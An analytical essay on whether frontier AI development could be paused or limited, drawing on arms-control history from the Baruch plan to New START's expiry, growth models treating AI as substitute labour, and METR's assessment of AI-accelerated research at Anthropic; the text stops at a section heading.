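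Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, gave part of an answer in an interview on 2 March with TBPN, a live technology talk show. He began with Robert Noyce, a founder of Intel, who was willing to sell chips to the government but not to design chips for it. Government orders were guaranteed but small, and the government would take the intellectual property. Designing a chip cost a great deal before the first sale, so Noyce wanted to spread that cost over the largest possible market.

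Thompson thinks this reasoning applies even more strongly to AI. He put government contracts in the single-digit billions of dollars, while a model costs hundreds of millions to develop and the industry's capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year. Spending on that scale is "only sustainable and viable if you're selling to everyone". AI also started in private companies that regard the state as one customer among many, whereas nuclear technology started as a government programme in which everyone took government control for granted.

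Thompson expects that if AI becomes a real source of power, governments will not tolerate a private executive deciding how they may use it, and will take control from the companies, by force if necessary. He stressed that he was not recommending this.

Thompson explains persuasively why frontier AI development is commercial, but he is less persuasive that it has to be. By his own figures, a large government could easily afford to develop a model. Much of the remaining spending is on data centres that serve customers, and a state that wanted a few powerful models for its own agencies would not need most of those centres. It would still need advanced chips, whose makers also depend on a mass market. The history of chips also supports Thompson's argument less than the Intel story suggests. War on the Rocks describes how the US Air Force paid Texas Instruments to produce early integrated circuits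 at scale. Those purchases helped manufacturers improve their methods and cut their costs, which made the later consumer market possible. A state can start an industry that private customers then sustain, and it could probably keep a smaller AI programme going if commercial development stopped.

A halt that applied only to companies would therefore leave governments free to continue. If it covered governments too, it would be easier to enforce in one respect, because a secret state programme could no longer draw on the money, chips and experience of a growing commercial industry.

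### Patel: regulate the uses, as with industrialisation

Patel answered Thompson on 11 March in an essay, *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. Thompson had written that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would have had every incentive to destroy it. Patel accepts this about nuclear weapons but rejects the comparison with AI. He argues that a bomb "does one thing", while AI resembles industrialisation, which changed every sector. By Thompson's logic, he says, a government during the Industrial Revolution could have seized any factory and ruined any manufacturer that refused to obey.

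Industrialisation also produced chemical weapons, aerial bombing and eventually the atomic bomb. Free societies restricted those weapons without putting the whole economy under state control. Patel wants the same approach to AI, with laws against specific destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, and laws that stop the government from using AI for mass surveillance.

He adds that several companies can build frontier models, so the Pentagon could have bought from another one. He agrees that if only one organisation could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, and its lead looked insurmountable, it should not be a private company. Much of his disagreement with Thompson comes from his forecast that no one will get that far ahead.

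Patel is also suspicious of broader controls. He grants that companies face a real coordination problem, since one that slows down to make its models safer may lose ground to the rest, and he accepts that regulation could help. But he fears that a government would stretch terms like "catastrophic risk" to punish models that criticise its policies or refuse its orders, and he says he does not know how to design a regulator that would not tempt a government to do this. Anyone who proposes a body that could halt AI development has to deal with this objection, because that body would control something people increasingly rely on for information and work.

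Governments regulated the production of the worst industrial weapons as well as their use, which weakens his historical argument. Nuclear inspectors visit civilian plants that enrich uranium. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans making and storing chemical weapons, and its inspectors visit commercial chemical factories. Governments regulated these earlier stages because a ban on use gave little protection once a weapon existed.

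Whether AI needs similar treatment depends on how much work it takes to do harm with a model once someone has it. Someone who asks a model for help with a pathogen still needs a laboratory, materials and time, and the police may catch them first. A model that can break into computer networks by itself leaves much less time to stop an attack. Existing laws against cyberattacks do little to stop foreign intelligence services or criminals whom nobody can identify. Patel's approach seems right for most of what AI does, but inadequate for a few abilities that are dangerous as soon as someone has them.

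### Limiting part of a useful technology

An essay from the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American defence think tank, goes further than Patel and calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that a treaty can count and cap. According to the essay, AI is a general-purpose capability, and states compete over the industrial base behind it: chips, chip factories and skilled people.

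This describes AI well, but it does not rule out every limit. Ships were essential to both commerce and war in 1922, when the great naval powers agreed at Washington to limit their battleships and aircraft carriers. They had found a part of the technology that mattered for war and that they could restrict without disrupting merchant shipping.

The nearest equivalent in AI may be the largest new training runs. A limit on these would let companies keep selling the models they already have, and let customers keep finding uses for them, of which there are probably many left. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview in which Amodei gave his revenue figures, argues that even expert users miss much of what current models can do. On this view, even if no new frontier model ever appeared, adoption and the income from it would keep growing for some time.

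In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, analyses a milder version, a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute. Neither country would have to stop such runs, but a stricter agreement could use the same threshold as a ceiling.

Daley points out that training compute is only a temporary stand-in for capability. Better algorithms could let a run below the threshold produce a model that the threshold was meant to prevent. Models can also gain abilities without a new training run, by using more compute to work through a problem. The parties would therefore have to keep lowering the threshold. Each reduction would bring more ordinary commercial work under the agreement, so the economic cost might start small and grow.

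### Can anyone tell civilian AI from military AI?

Another approach would be to limit only military AI, which would require each side to distinguish it from commercial AI. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have studied this problem across two dozen weapon technologies, from machine guns to satellites. They found that nearly all of them have both military and civilian uses, so dual use cannot by itself explain why arms control fails. They therefore look at two more specific properties.

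*Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell a military application from a civilian one. If the two are hard to tell apart, each side needs to inspect the other more closely. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If it is used everywhere, an inspector who comes to check one thing will learn about many others, so governments will be reluctant to let inspectors in.

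| Technology | Easy to distinguish? | Widely integrated? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range rockets from about 1970 | Yes | No | The superpowers agreed limits on missiles |
| Warships between the world wars | Yes | Yes | Treaties limited tonnage and relied on each state's own intelligence, with no inspectors |
| Production of nuclear material | No | No | States accepted intrusive inspections |
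| Satellites from the 1970s | No | Yes | Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed |

Enriched uranium is hard to control because the same plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. States solved this problem by letting inspectors in, which they could accept because inspectors learn little from a nuclear plant about the rest of a country's economy or army. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors for industrial espionage, but they also saw that inspections would reassure Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

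Military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and sites to launch satellites and test missiles. The Americans wanted to inspect both missile and space launch sites, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch pads. The United States could tell them apart from a distance and stopped asking for inspections. Spacecraft that service satellites, however, became harder to distinguish from weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to have the American Space Shuttle counted as a weapon.

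AI looks most like the satellites. In RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe place it in a "dead zone", where states would need to see a great deal of each other's activity but would be unwilling to reveal it. Hickey (2024) adds in *The GPT Dilemma* that general-purpose models make it cheaper to turn a civilian system to military use. Daley notes that a single computing cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes at once.

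Civilian and military uses are even harder to separate in a model that both writes software and finds security flaws, because both uses rely on the same skill. In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Anyone can buy Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in those fields have to apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. The two products differ in their safeguards and customer checks, so an inspector who watched the training run could not have told which one Anthropic was making.

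However, Vaynman and Volpe's evidence should not settle the matter. They studied weapons and the vehicles that carry them, but not technologies that improve weapons, such as electricity. AI is largely a technology of the kind they left out. States have never limited such technologies by treaty, but they have seldom had much reason to try. The dead zone also contains one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans an entire class of weapons without a reliable way to verify compliance. So a treaty in the dead zone is possible, but each side has to rely heavily on the other's word.

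Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to recognise. In Kreps and colleagues' description of the plan, leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" and agree on standards such as separate hardware or verifiable watermarks for military systems. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid losing access to markets. Missiles became distinguishable because armies had their own reasons to put them in silos. Armies have less reason to keep AI separate, since they benefit from buying technology that the commercial market has already funded. A state that wanted to cheat could also run an unmarked civilian model.

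Governments can also avoid the problem by limiting civilian and military activity alike. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited all nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, although American engineers had hoped to use them to dig canals and harbours. Nobody had to judge whether an explosion was peaceful, and the world lost very little by not digging canals this way. A limit on all large AI training runs would likewise spare inspectors from judging each run's purpose, but it would also stop the civilian models that investors have already spent hundreds of billions of dollars preparing to build.

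## AI as a substitute for labour

How much an economy would lose by stopping new civilian AI models depends on what those models contribute. Economists often estimate this by treating AI as extra workers, because they already know a good deal about what happens when a country gains workers. The same method can yield a small loss or a ruinous one, depending on assumptions about how many workers AI adds, how fast they work and which jobs they can do.

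### Adding AI workers to an economy

A standard formula for a country's output is:

Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

Y is output, K is capital (buildings, machines and other equipment) and L is labour. A covers technology and anything else that affects how much a given amount of capital and labour can produce. The exponents are also shares of income, so owners of capital receive 40% and workers 60%. These round numbers are realistic. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) puts the shares at 35% and 65% for American private business since 1950.

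Suppose a country has 160 million workers, roughly as many as the United States, and AI that can do any job as well as a person adds the equivalent of another 40 million. Labour then grows from 160 million to 200 million, a factor of 1.25. If capital stays the same, output grows by a factor of 1.25^0.6, or about 14%. The gain is smaller than 25% because more workers share the same equipment. For the same reason, pay per worker falls by about 9% if it follows what one more worker adds to output, while the owners of capital earn 14% more.

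The assumption that AI can do any job is a strong one. Economists measure how far it holds with the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily one input can replace another while output stays the same. If AI work becomes 1% cheaper relative to human work, and employers respond by raising the ratio of AI to human work by 2% while producing the same output, the elasticity is 2. For perfect substitutes it is infinite. When it is below 1, both kinds of work are essential, and an endless supply of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other. At zero, the two are useful only in a fixed ratio, like left and right shoes.

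### AI that can do only half the work

Now suppose AI can do only half of all tasks but supplies unlimited work on that half. People have to do everything else, and the elasticity between the two halves is 0.5. Let x be the amount of work done on AI's half, compared with today, and z the amount done on the human half. With this elasticity, effective labour is:

2 ÷ (1/x + 1/z)

Today x and z are both 1, so effective labour is 1. As AI pushes x towards infinity, 1/x approaches zero and effective labour approaches 2z. If people stay in their old jobs, z remains 1 and effective labour can at most double, which raises output by a factor of 2^0.6, or about 52%. If everyone whose job AI has taken over moves to the human half, z doubles too, so effective labour quadruples and output reaches about 2.3 times its old level.

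Most of the gain comes early. A tenfold increase in the work done on AI's half of the tasks raises output by 43% if people don't move to other tasks, and going from tenfold to infinity adds only another 9 percentage points. After that, more AI adds very little unless it can do something new.

The share of tasks that AI can do matters far more, as the table shows for unlimited AI, fixed capital and the same elasticity.

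| Share of tasks AI can do | Output if people stay put | Output if everyone moves to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.07 times today's | 1.13 times |
| 50% | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| 90% | 4 times | 16 times |

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, uses the same two assumptions about workers in *GATE* (2025), a much larger model of AI and the economy. In the default version, workers move freely to tasks AI cannot yet do. In the alternative, each worker can do only one task and stops working when AI takes it over. Epoch AI treats these as extremes, and the truth is presumably between them, since a laid-off translator can retrain as a nurse, but it takes years.

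### From a larger economy to a faster-growing one

These gains happen once. They leave the economy larger, but it does not necessarily grow faster afterwards. Faster growth comes from reinvestment.

In an ordinary economy, investment has diminishing returns because investors can build machines but not people. Doubling capital alone multiplies output by only 2^0.4, an increase of 32%. If AI can do every job, investors can also add labour, as in *GATE*, by buying chips and the electricity to run them. Doubling capital and labour together doubles output, and the proceeds can pay for the next doubling.

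How fast an automated economy grows depends on what an AI worker costs. Suppose a fully automated economy invests 30% of its output each year, loses 5% of its capital to wear and tear, and needs $3 of capital, including AI, to produce $1 of output a year. It can sustain growth of 5% a year. If cheaper AI reduces the capital needed to $1, growth rises to 25%. Limited land and raw materials would eventually slow growth, and *GATE* accounts for these limits.

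AI workers could also do research, which raises A. Good ideas tend to get harder to find, so in most models of this type a fixed number of researchers makes slower and slower progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies this to AI that improves AI. Progress accelerates if doubling research effort makes AI more than twice as good, because the better AI then supplies more than the next doubling of effort, and it slows if AI becomes less than twice as good. Efficiency gains let the same chips run more copies of a model, which the paper compares to population growth. Each copy needs compute, so chips and software efficiency limit the number of AI workers.

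### Weak links

The main objection is that some work does not speed up. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that playing a string quartet takes as many players and as much time as it did when the composer was alive. As the rest of the economy becomes more productive, such work becomes relatively expensive and takes up a larger share of spending. By the same reasoning, the more tasks AI does cheaply, the more the economy depends on the tasks it can't do.

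Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, both at Stanford, call these tasks weak links. They set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3, lower than in the example above. Unlimited AI on half of all tasks would then raise output by only 20% if people stayed in their current tasks, and by 81% if everyone moved to the remaining ones. They chose 0.3 partly because studies of how easily capital replaces labour mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7, and partly because of what happened to computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet computers' share of American business income has fallen since 2000, from about 4.3% to 3%, because computing became so cheap.

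In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the broad pattern of past automation. If AI instead makes the whole economy advance like the computer industry, growth explodes and incomes become infinite in the model, but not until around 2060, after machines have taken over the last weak links.

The disagreement is over that last condition. An elasticity of 0.3 matters only while people still have to do something essential. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor accepts much of this reasoning but expects automation to come sooner, and predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Jones and Tonetti consider.

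Growth could also become very fast before automation is complete. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), which reviews this literature, Davidson and colleagues find that runaway growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough. In the half-the-tasks example, if AI is unlimited and people always move to the tasks that are left, effective labour quadruples each time the remaining share of tasks halves. If that share halved every year, output would more than double every year, although people would always have some work left. If the share fell slowly, the result would look much like ordinary growth.

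The historical half of Jones and Tonetti's paper is more relevant to what would be lost by halting new models. They estimate that if American businesses had kept improving their machines after 1950 but had never used them for new tasks, 87% of the later growth in productivity would not have happened. It is hard to measure which tasks businesses automated and when, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic". If the estimate is roughly right, AI that only gets cheaper at what it already does is worth much less than AI that keeps learning to do more. After a halt, AI could spread to new tasks only until businesses ran out of new uses for existing models.

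### What giving it up would cost

Two opposite conclusions about restraint follow from the same model.

If AI does only what people could do, a state can forgo it and hire people, so AI is worth at most the wages it saves. If an intelligence agency used AI to do the work of 10,000 analysts who would each cost $150,000 a year, replacing the AI with people would cost $1.5 billion a year, well under 1% of the American defence budget. A government might pay that for a treaty limiting AI if it considered the treaty valuable. Nuclear weapons are different because no affordable number of soldiers could threaten to destroy a country within hours.

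Wages also set an upper limit on AI's value to the whole economy, as long as AI adds only a modest number of workers. In the example with 40 million AI workers, hiring 40 million people at the old wage instead would cost 15% of the old output, slightly more than the 14% gain from AI. But no country has 40 million trained people waiting to be hired, and immigration on that scale would take decades. Without AI, the state would therefore have to go without the work, and the wage bill would only be an upper limit on what it gave up.

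Because AI labour can be copied for as long as the chips last, a state that goes without it would keep falling further behind a rival that uses it. If the two economies started out equal and grew by 2% and 10% a year, the slower one would be less than half the size of the other after ten years and less than a quarter after twenty. Since a larger economy can support larger armed forces, the state would also fall behind militarily. Some opponents of a pause use models of this sort to argue that halting AI would mean giving up most future growth.

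Four facts determine which conclusion is closer to the truth in a particular case.

| | Hiring people is a fair substitute | Hiring people is a poor substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | AI does the work of thousands | AI does the work of millions, and the number keeps rising |
| Speed | The work can wait, or many people can share it | Each step depends on the last, or an enemy is moving |
| Expertise | Universities can train more people | Very few people in the world have the skill |
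| Share of tasks | Slow human steps remain, so extra AI adds little | AI does nearly every step |

A low share of tasks can limit the gains from the other three. A laboratory with one fume cupboard will not discover much more with a million brilliant AI chemists than with ten.

### What has happened to jobs

The most closely watched evidence on whether AI is already replacing workers on a large scale comes from payroll data. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, compare American workers in occupations more exposed to AI, meaning those where AI can do many of the tasks, with workers in less exposed ones. They find no widespread loss of jobs. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the more exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with employment in the less exposed ones, a gap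 that was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers have no comparable gap. The gap among young workers has grown mainly because employers hire fewer of them.

The details fit the half-the-tasks example fairly well. The declines are concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it to assist workers. Young people have lost ground in jobs that depend on knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures, while employment of experienced workers has grown in jobs that depend on knowledge gained through practice. If AI makes textbook knowledge abundant, the knowledge AI lacks should become more valuable.

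How much of this decline AI caused is uncertain. Iscenko and Millet (2026) concluded that AI probably did not explain the 16% decline reported in an earlier version of the study. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors have since tested several other explanations, though they do not claim to have proved a cause. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms and when they account for interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, part of it began before generative AI was widely used, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys.

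AI could be a good substitute for labour even though mass unemployment has not occurred. In the simplest version of the model, adding 40 million AI workers lowers pay, but everyone stays employed. Base pay has not moved much so far, which suggests that AI still adds only a small amount of labour compared with the whole workforce.

*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, sorts forecasters into three groups. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace much white-collar labour within about a decade. The "patient" expect change over several decades, because AI is unreliable and companies are slow to reorganise. The "excited" expect AI to create more work for people than it removes. In terms of the model, the alarmed and the patient disagree mainly about how quickly the share of tasks done by AI will rise. The excited think the remaining human tasks will expand as people spend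 their new wealth on things they want other people to do.

Tawil's evidence on capability is mixed. Expert judges rated the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as equal to or better than a professional's 83% of the time on a set of professional tasks that took people seven hours on average. But the best system tested by March 2026 matched human quality on only about 4% of a collection of freelance projects that would take a person several days. Newer models have come out since, so that figure is probably too low now. Reliability may change more slowly. A model that is right 99% of the time can still require someone to check all of its work, and the checking then becomes the bottleneck.

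### What has happened to AI research

A larger effect is most likely at AI companies, because most of their research happens on computers, their staff know how to use the tools, and they can run models that nobody else has. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its researchers spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

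Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times if models from other companies are included. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a separate review of Anthropic's August risk report (2026), METR thought it plausible that the company's models had already passed its early-warning threshold for automated research in July.

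Even a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in research labour. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026):

- Models improve through better algorithms and through more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for total progress to double.
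- Better algorithms require both researchers and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase four- to ninefold.
- The easy discoveries come first. After several months at the faster pace, keeping it up takes more labour still, perhaps ten times the original amount.

Anthropic employees informally reported a gain of about twelve times, which is similar to Cotra's estimate and lends it some support. But people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

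Cotra interprets the tenfold figure to mean that each researcher works as if every day were ten days long. Giving each researcher nine colleagues would usually achieve less, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. They have to divide the work, explain it to one another and wait for results. Cotra thinks Anthropic probably could not have sped up its research this much however many people it hired. If so, the wages of extra staff do not set a useful upper limit on what AI was worth to the company.

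Thomas Kwa, another METR researcher, reaches a smaller number using a different method. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were each producing eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, although the company warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with that half. He also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between coding and other research work, so a researcher's output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

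The estimate depends little on the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work, staying between about 2.75 and 2.9 for elasticities from 0.5 to 2. If the two are poor substitutes, researchers would have moved time from coding to other work, so AI must have made coding far faster for them to produce eight times as much code. If they are good substitutes, researchers would have spent nearly all their time coding, so a smaller speed-up would explain the same amount of code.

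The calculation also tests the weak-links argument. If other research work were a strict bottleneck, with an elasticity of zero, nobody could have used more than twice as much code. Either the bottleneck is less strict or much of the new code adds little value. Kwa takes the second possibility seriously. Programmers in the 2025 experiment wrote longer code when they had AI, and METR staff now generate a lot of software they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa estimates a gain of about 2.5 times from coding tools alone, and notes that some colleagues disagree.

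Kwa also cites a formula under which a researcher would need to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of research and development. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress would require a researcher to become ten times as productive. The figures measure somewhat different things, since Cotra counts the contribution of training compute separately and allows for discoveries getting harder, but the gap still shows how much the implied amount of AI labour depends on the formula.

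It is also unclear whether spending more on AI can keep replacing researchers. METR compared what AI agents and people achieve for the same money when they try to speed up the training of a small language model. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that agents were worth paying for only up to a few thousand dollars, whereas people had put in an estimated $250,000 of effort. The models METR tested are now a generation old, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

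*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists what could slow automated research: tasks that still need people, compute for experiments, compute for training, and data. METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding too, which Mowshowitz (2026) complains about in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

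AI research could therefore speed up well before the rest of the economy, where more of the work involves patients, building sites and customers. In a METR (2026) survey, technical workers said AI made them about three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. A government that relies on growth statistics could miss signs that AI has become strategically important.

### Analysts, programmers, weapons scientists and soldiers

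Armed forces and intelligence agencies employ people for many tasks that AI does well, but the case for replacing them varies by job.

Intelligence analysts read reports, translate intercepted messages and study images. In peacetime, an agency that gave up AI could hire more analysts, so the cost of their wages is a reasonable guide to what AI is worth to the agency. Wages are a poor guide when sensors collect far more than any workforce could look at, or when a crisis requires fast analysis. If an analyst finds a mobile missile launcher in a satellite image six hours late, the launcher will have moved. A thousand extra analysts could search more images, but each would still need time to look, check and report.

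Expertise matters most in finding security flaws, and this is where AI looks least like ordinary labour that a state could get by paying wages. Mythos Preview found a flaw in OpenBSD that had been there for 27 years, in software that skilled people examine closely. Nobody is known to have found it earlier, though governments could have hired more experts at any time. Such experts are scarce, take years to train, and many prefer to work elsewhere. A model with the same skill can work on thousands of programs at once.

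Weapons scientists fall somewhere between the two. AI can supply calculations, designs and simulations, but scientists also need materials, test sites and factories. Most of the Manhattan Project's money went on plants to produce enriched uranium and plutonium, and only about 4% went on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Free and unlimited designers would have saved little on salaries, but they might have saved time or found a cheaper way to produce the material, either of which would have been worth much more. A weapon that consists mainly of software needs no equivalent of the enrichment plants.

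Soldiers do physical work under attack, so AI needs machines to replace them. Drones have taken over much of the scouting and killing in Ukraine, but people still hold the trenches. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) analyses an economy in which at least one essential physical task can never be automated, and people keep working even with unlimited compute. If holding territory is such a task, an army with unlimited AI analysts and planners will still be limited by how many infantry it has. Robots could remove this limit, but each one has to be manufactured, so they would spread much more slowly than software.

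In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones points out that weak links slow down AI's benefits but may speed up its risks. To produce something, a society has to get every step right, whereas an attacker may need to break only one. An AI that was superhuman at software and mediocre at everything else would do little for national income, yet a hostile user could use it to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. AI could therefore become militarily important while adding little to growth, so estimates of its effect on growth are a poor guide to its strategic significance.

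### A rival with more people

AI labour also makes the size of a state's workforce depend more on its compute and less on its population. Suppose one state has 160 million workers and its rival has 640 million, roughly the ratio between the United States and China. The smaller state cannot hire enough people to close that gap. If AI can do every job and each state adds a billion AI workers, the totals become 1.16 billion and 1.64 billion, and the rival's workforce shrinks from four times as large to 1.4 times. If the smaller state has more chips and adds a billion AI workers while its rival adds 300 million, the smaller state has the larger workforce, with 1.16 billion workers to its rival's 940 million.

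The result is different if AI can do only half of all tasks. When both states have unlimited AI, effective labour in each is proportional to its human workforce, so the rival keeps its fourfold advantage. If only the smaller state has AI, and all its people move to the remaining tasks, its effective labour quadruples and matches the rival's. It would lose this parity if the rival also got AI, so it has a reason to favour non-proliferation over a limit that binds both sides.

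An equal limit on AI would therefore return some of the advantage to whichever state had more people, and take the most from the state that had been using chips to make up for having fewer. This gives the United States a reason to resist a common limit, even if it fears AI, and China a reason to want one. But China's working-age population is shrinking, and it may also come to value AI labour to make up for having fewer workers.

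Nuclear weapons made population matter less in another way. France has fewer than 70 million people, but its nuclear-armed submarines deter states with many times its population. Extra labour, human or artificial, would not overcome that deterrent unless some of it went into finding the submarines or stopping their missiles.

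## What nuclear restraint achieved, and under what conditions

Ten months after Hiroshima, when no other country had an atomic bomb, the United States offered to give up its own. The offer failed. Over the following decades the nuclear powers agreed to limit testing, the spread of the bomb and the size of their arsenals, but mostly after they had built large numbers of weapons.

### The offer of 1946

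The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted talks to start before the bomb was finished. In 1944 he urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the project, but they did not take his advice. By March 1946 the State Department had a detailed plan, written by a group around Oppenheimer. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the group did not think inspections would be enough. It wanted a United Nations agency to own the world's uranium mines and carry out all the dangerous work. The agency would spread its plants across several countries, so that no single country would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed.

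President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. Baruch told the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). He also made the plan harder for Moscow to accept. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment, and the first step would be a survey of Soviet resources. The United States would hand over its bombs only at the end. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviets had just two cards, the secrecy of their research and of their uranium supplies, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

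The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which the United States would destroy its bombs within three months and each country would punish its own violators. In December the UN's atomic energy commission backed Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined" because several causes would each probably have been enough. Stalin had committed himself to a Soviet bomb and did not want foreign inspectors, who might find targets for an American attack. Many officials in Washington saw no need to trade away a monopoly they expected to keep for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile, and believed the Soviets lacked good uranium. The Soviets tested a bomb in August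 1949, close to the four years that two of Roosevelt's science advisers had predicted in 1944.

Neither side stopped work on nuclear weapons during the negotiations. Their combined arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

### The limits that rivals accepted

The first major nuclear treaty left out underground tests, which were the hardest to check. Early in 1963, Daley recounts, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The numbers reflected how much doubt each government would accept, not a technical calculation. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites, where they might also learn other secrets. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have since built a general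 theory of arms control on this trade-off between checking compliance and exposing secrets.

The negotiators never agreed on a number, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty they signed that summer did not ban underground tests. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow weapons development. Both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 mainly restricted countries without nuclear weapons. The five states that had already tested a bomb could keep their weapons. Everyone else who joined promised not to acquire any, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise by the five to pursue disarmament. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). It required little of the superpowers in the short term because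 it set no date for disarmament.

The United States and the Soviet Union first limited their own long-range missiles in 1972, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). One agreement froze the number of launchers for five years. It did not limit warheads, so both sides fitted missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed the same day, allowed each country two small missile-defence sites, later reduced to one. If one side had built a large defence, the other would have added missiles to overwhelm it, so limiting defences removed a reason to build more missiles. In *Cold War to Code War*, the campaign group ControlAI accepts that SALT did not really reduce arsenals but says it prepared the way for treaties that did.

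The first of these was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, under which each side's inspectors watched the other destroy its missiles. The United States left it in 2019, accusing Russia of building a banned missile. The last was New START, which from 2011 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine.

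### The end of New START

New START expired in February 2026 and nothing has replaced it. For the first time in more than half a century, no treaty caps the two largest arsenals, as the Associated Press noted in *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026).

Both governments had reasons to let New START lapse. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, blames the war in Ukraine and American worries that China's build-up had made the US arsenal too small. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits in place temporarily, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Those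 months passed without a treaty. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

On 19 November Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, the first summit of its kind. They promised talks on nuclear risks and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence Reagan and Gorbachev first endorsed in 1985. They set out no steps to limit their arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and gave no date for the talks to start.

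### Fewer warheads, but newer ones

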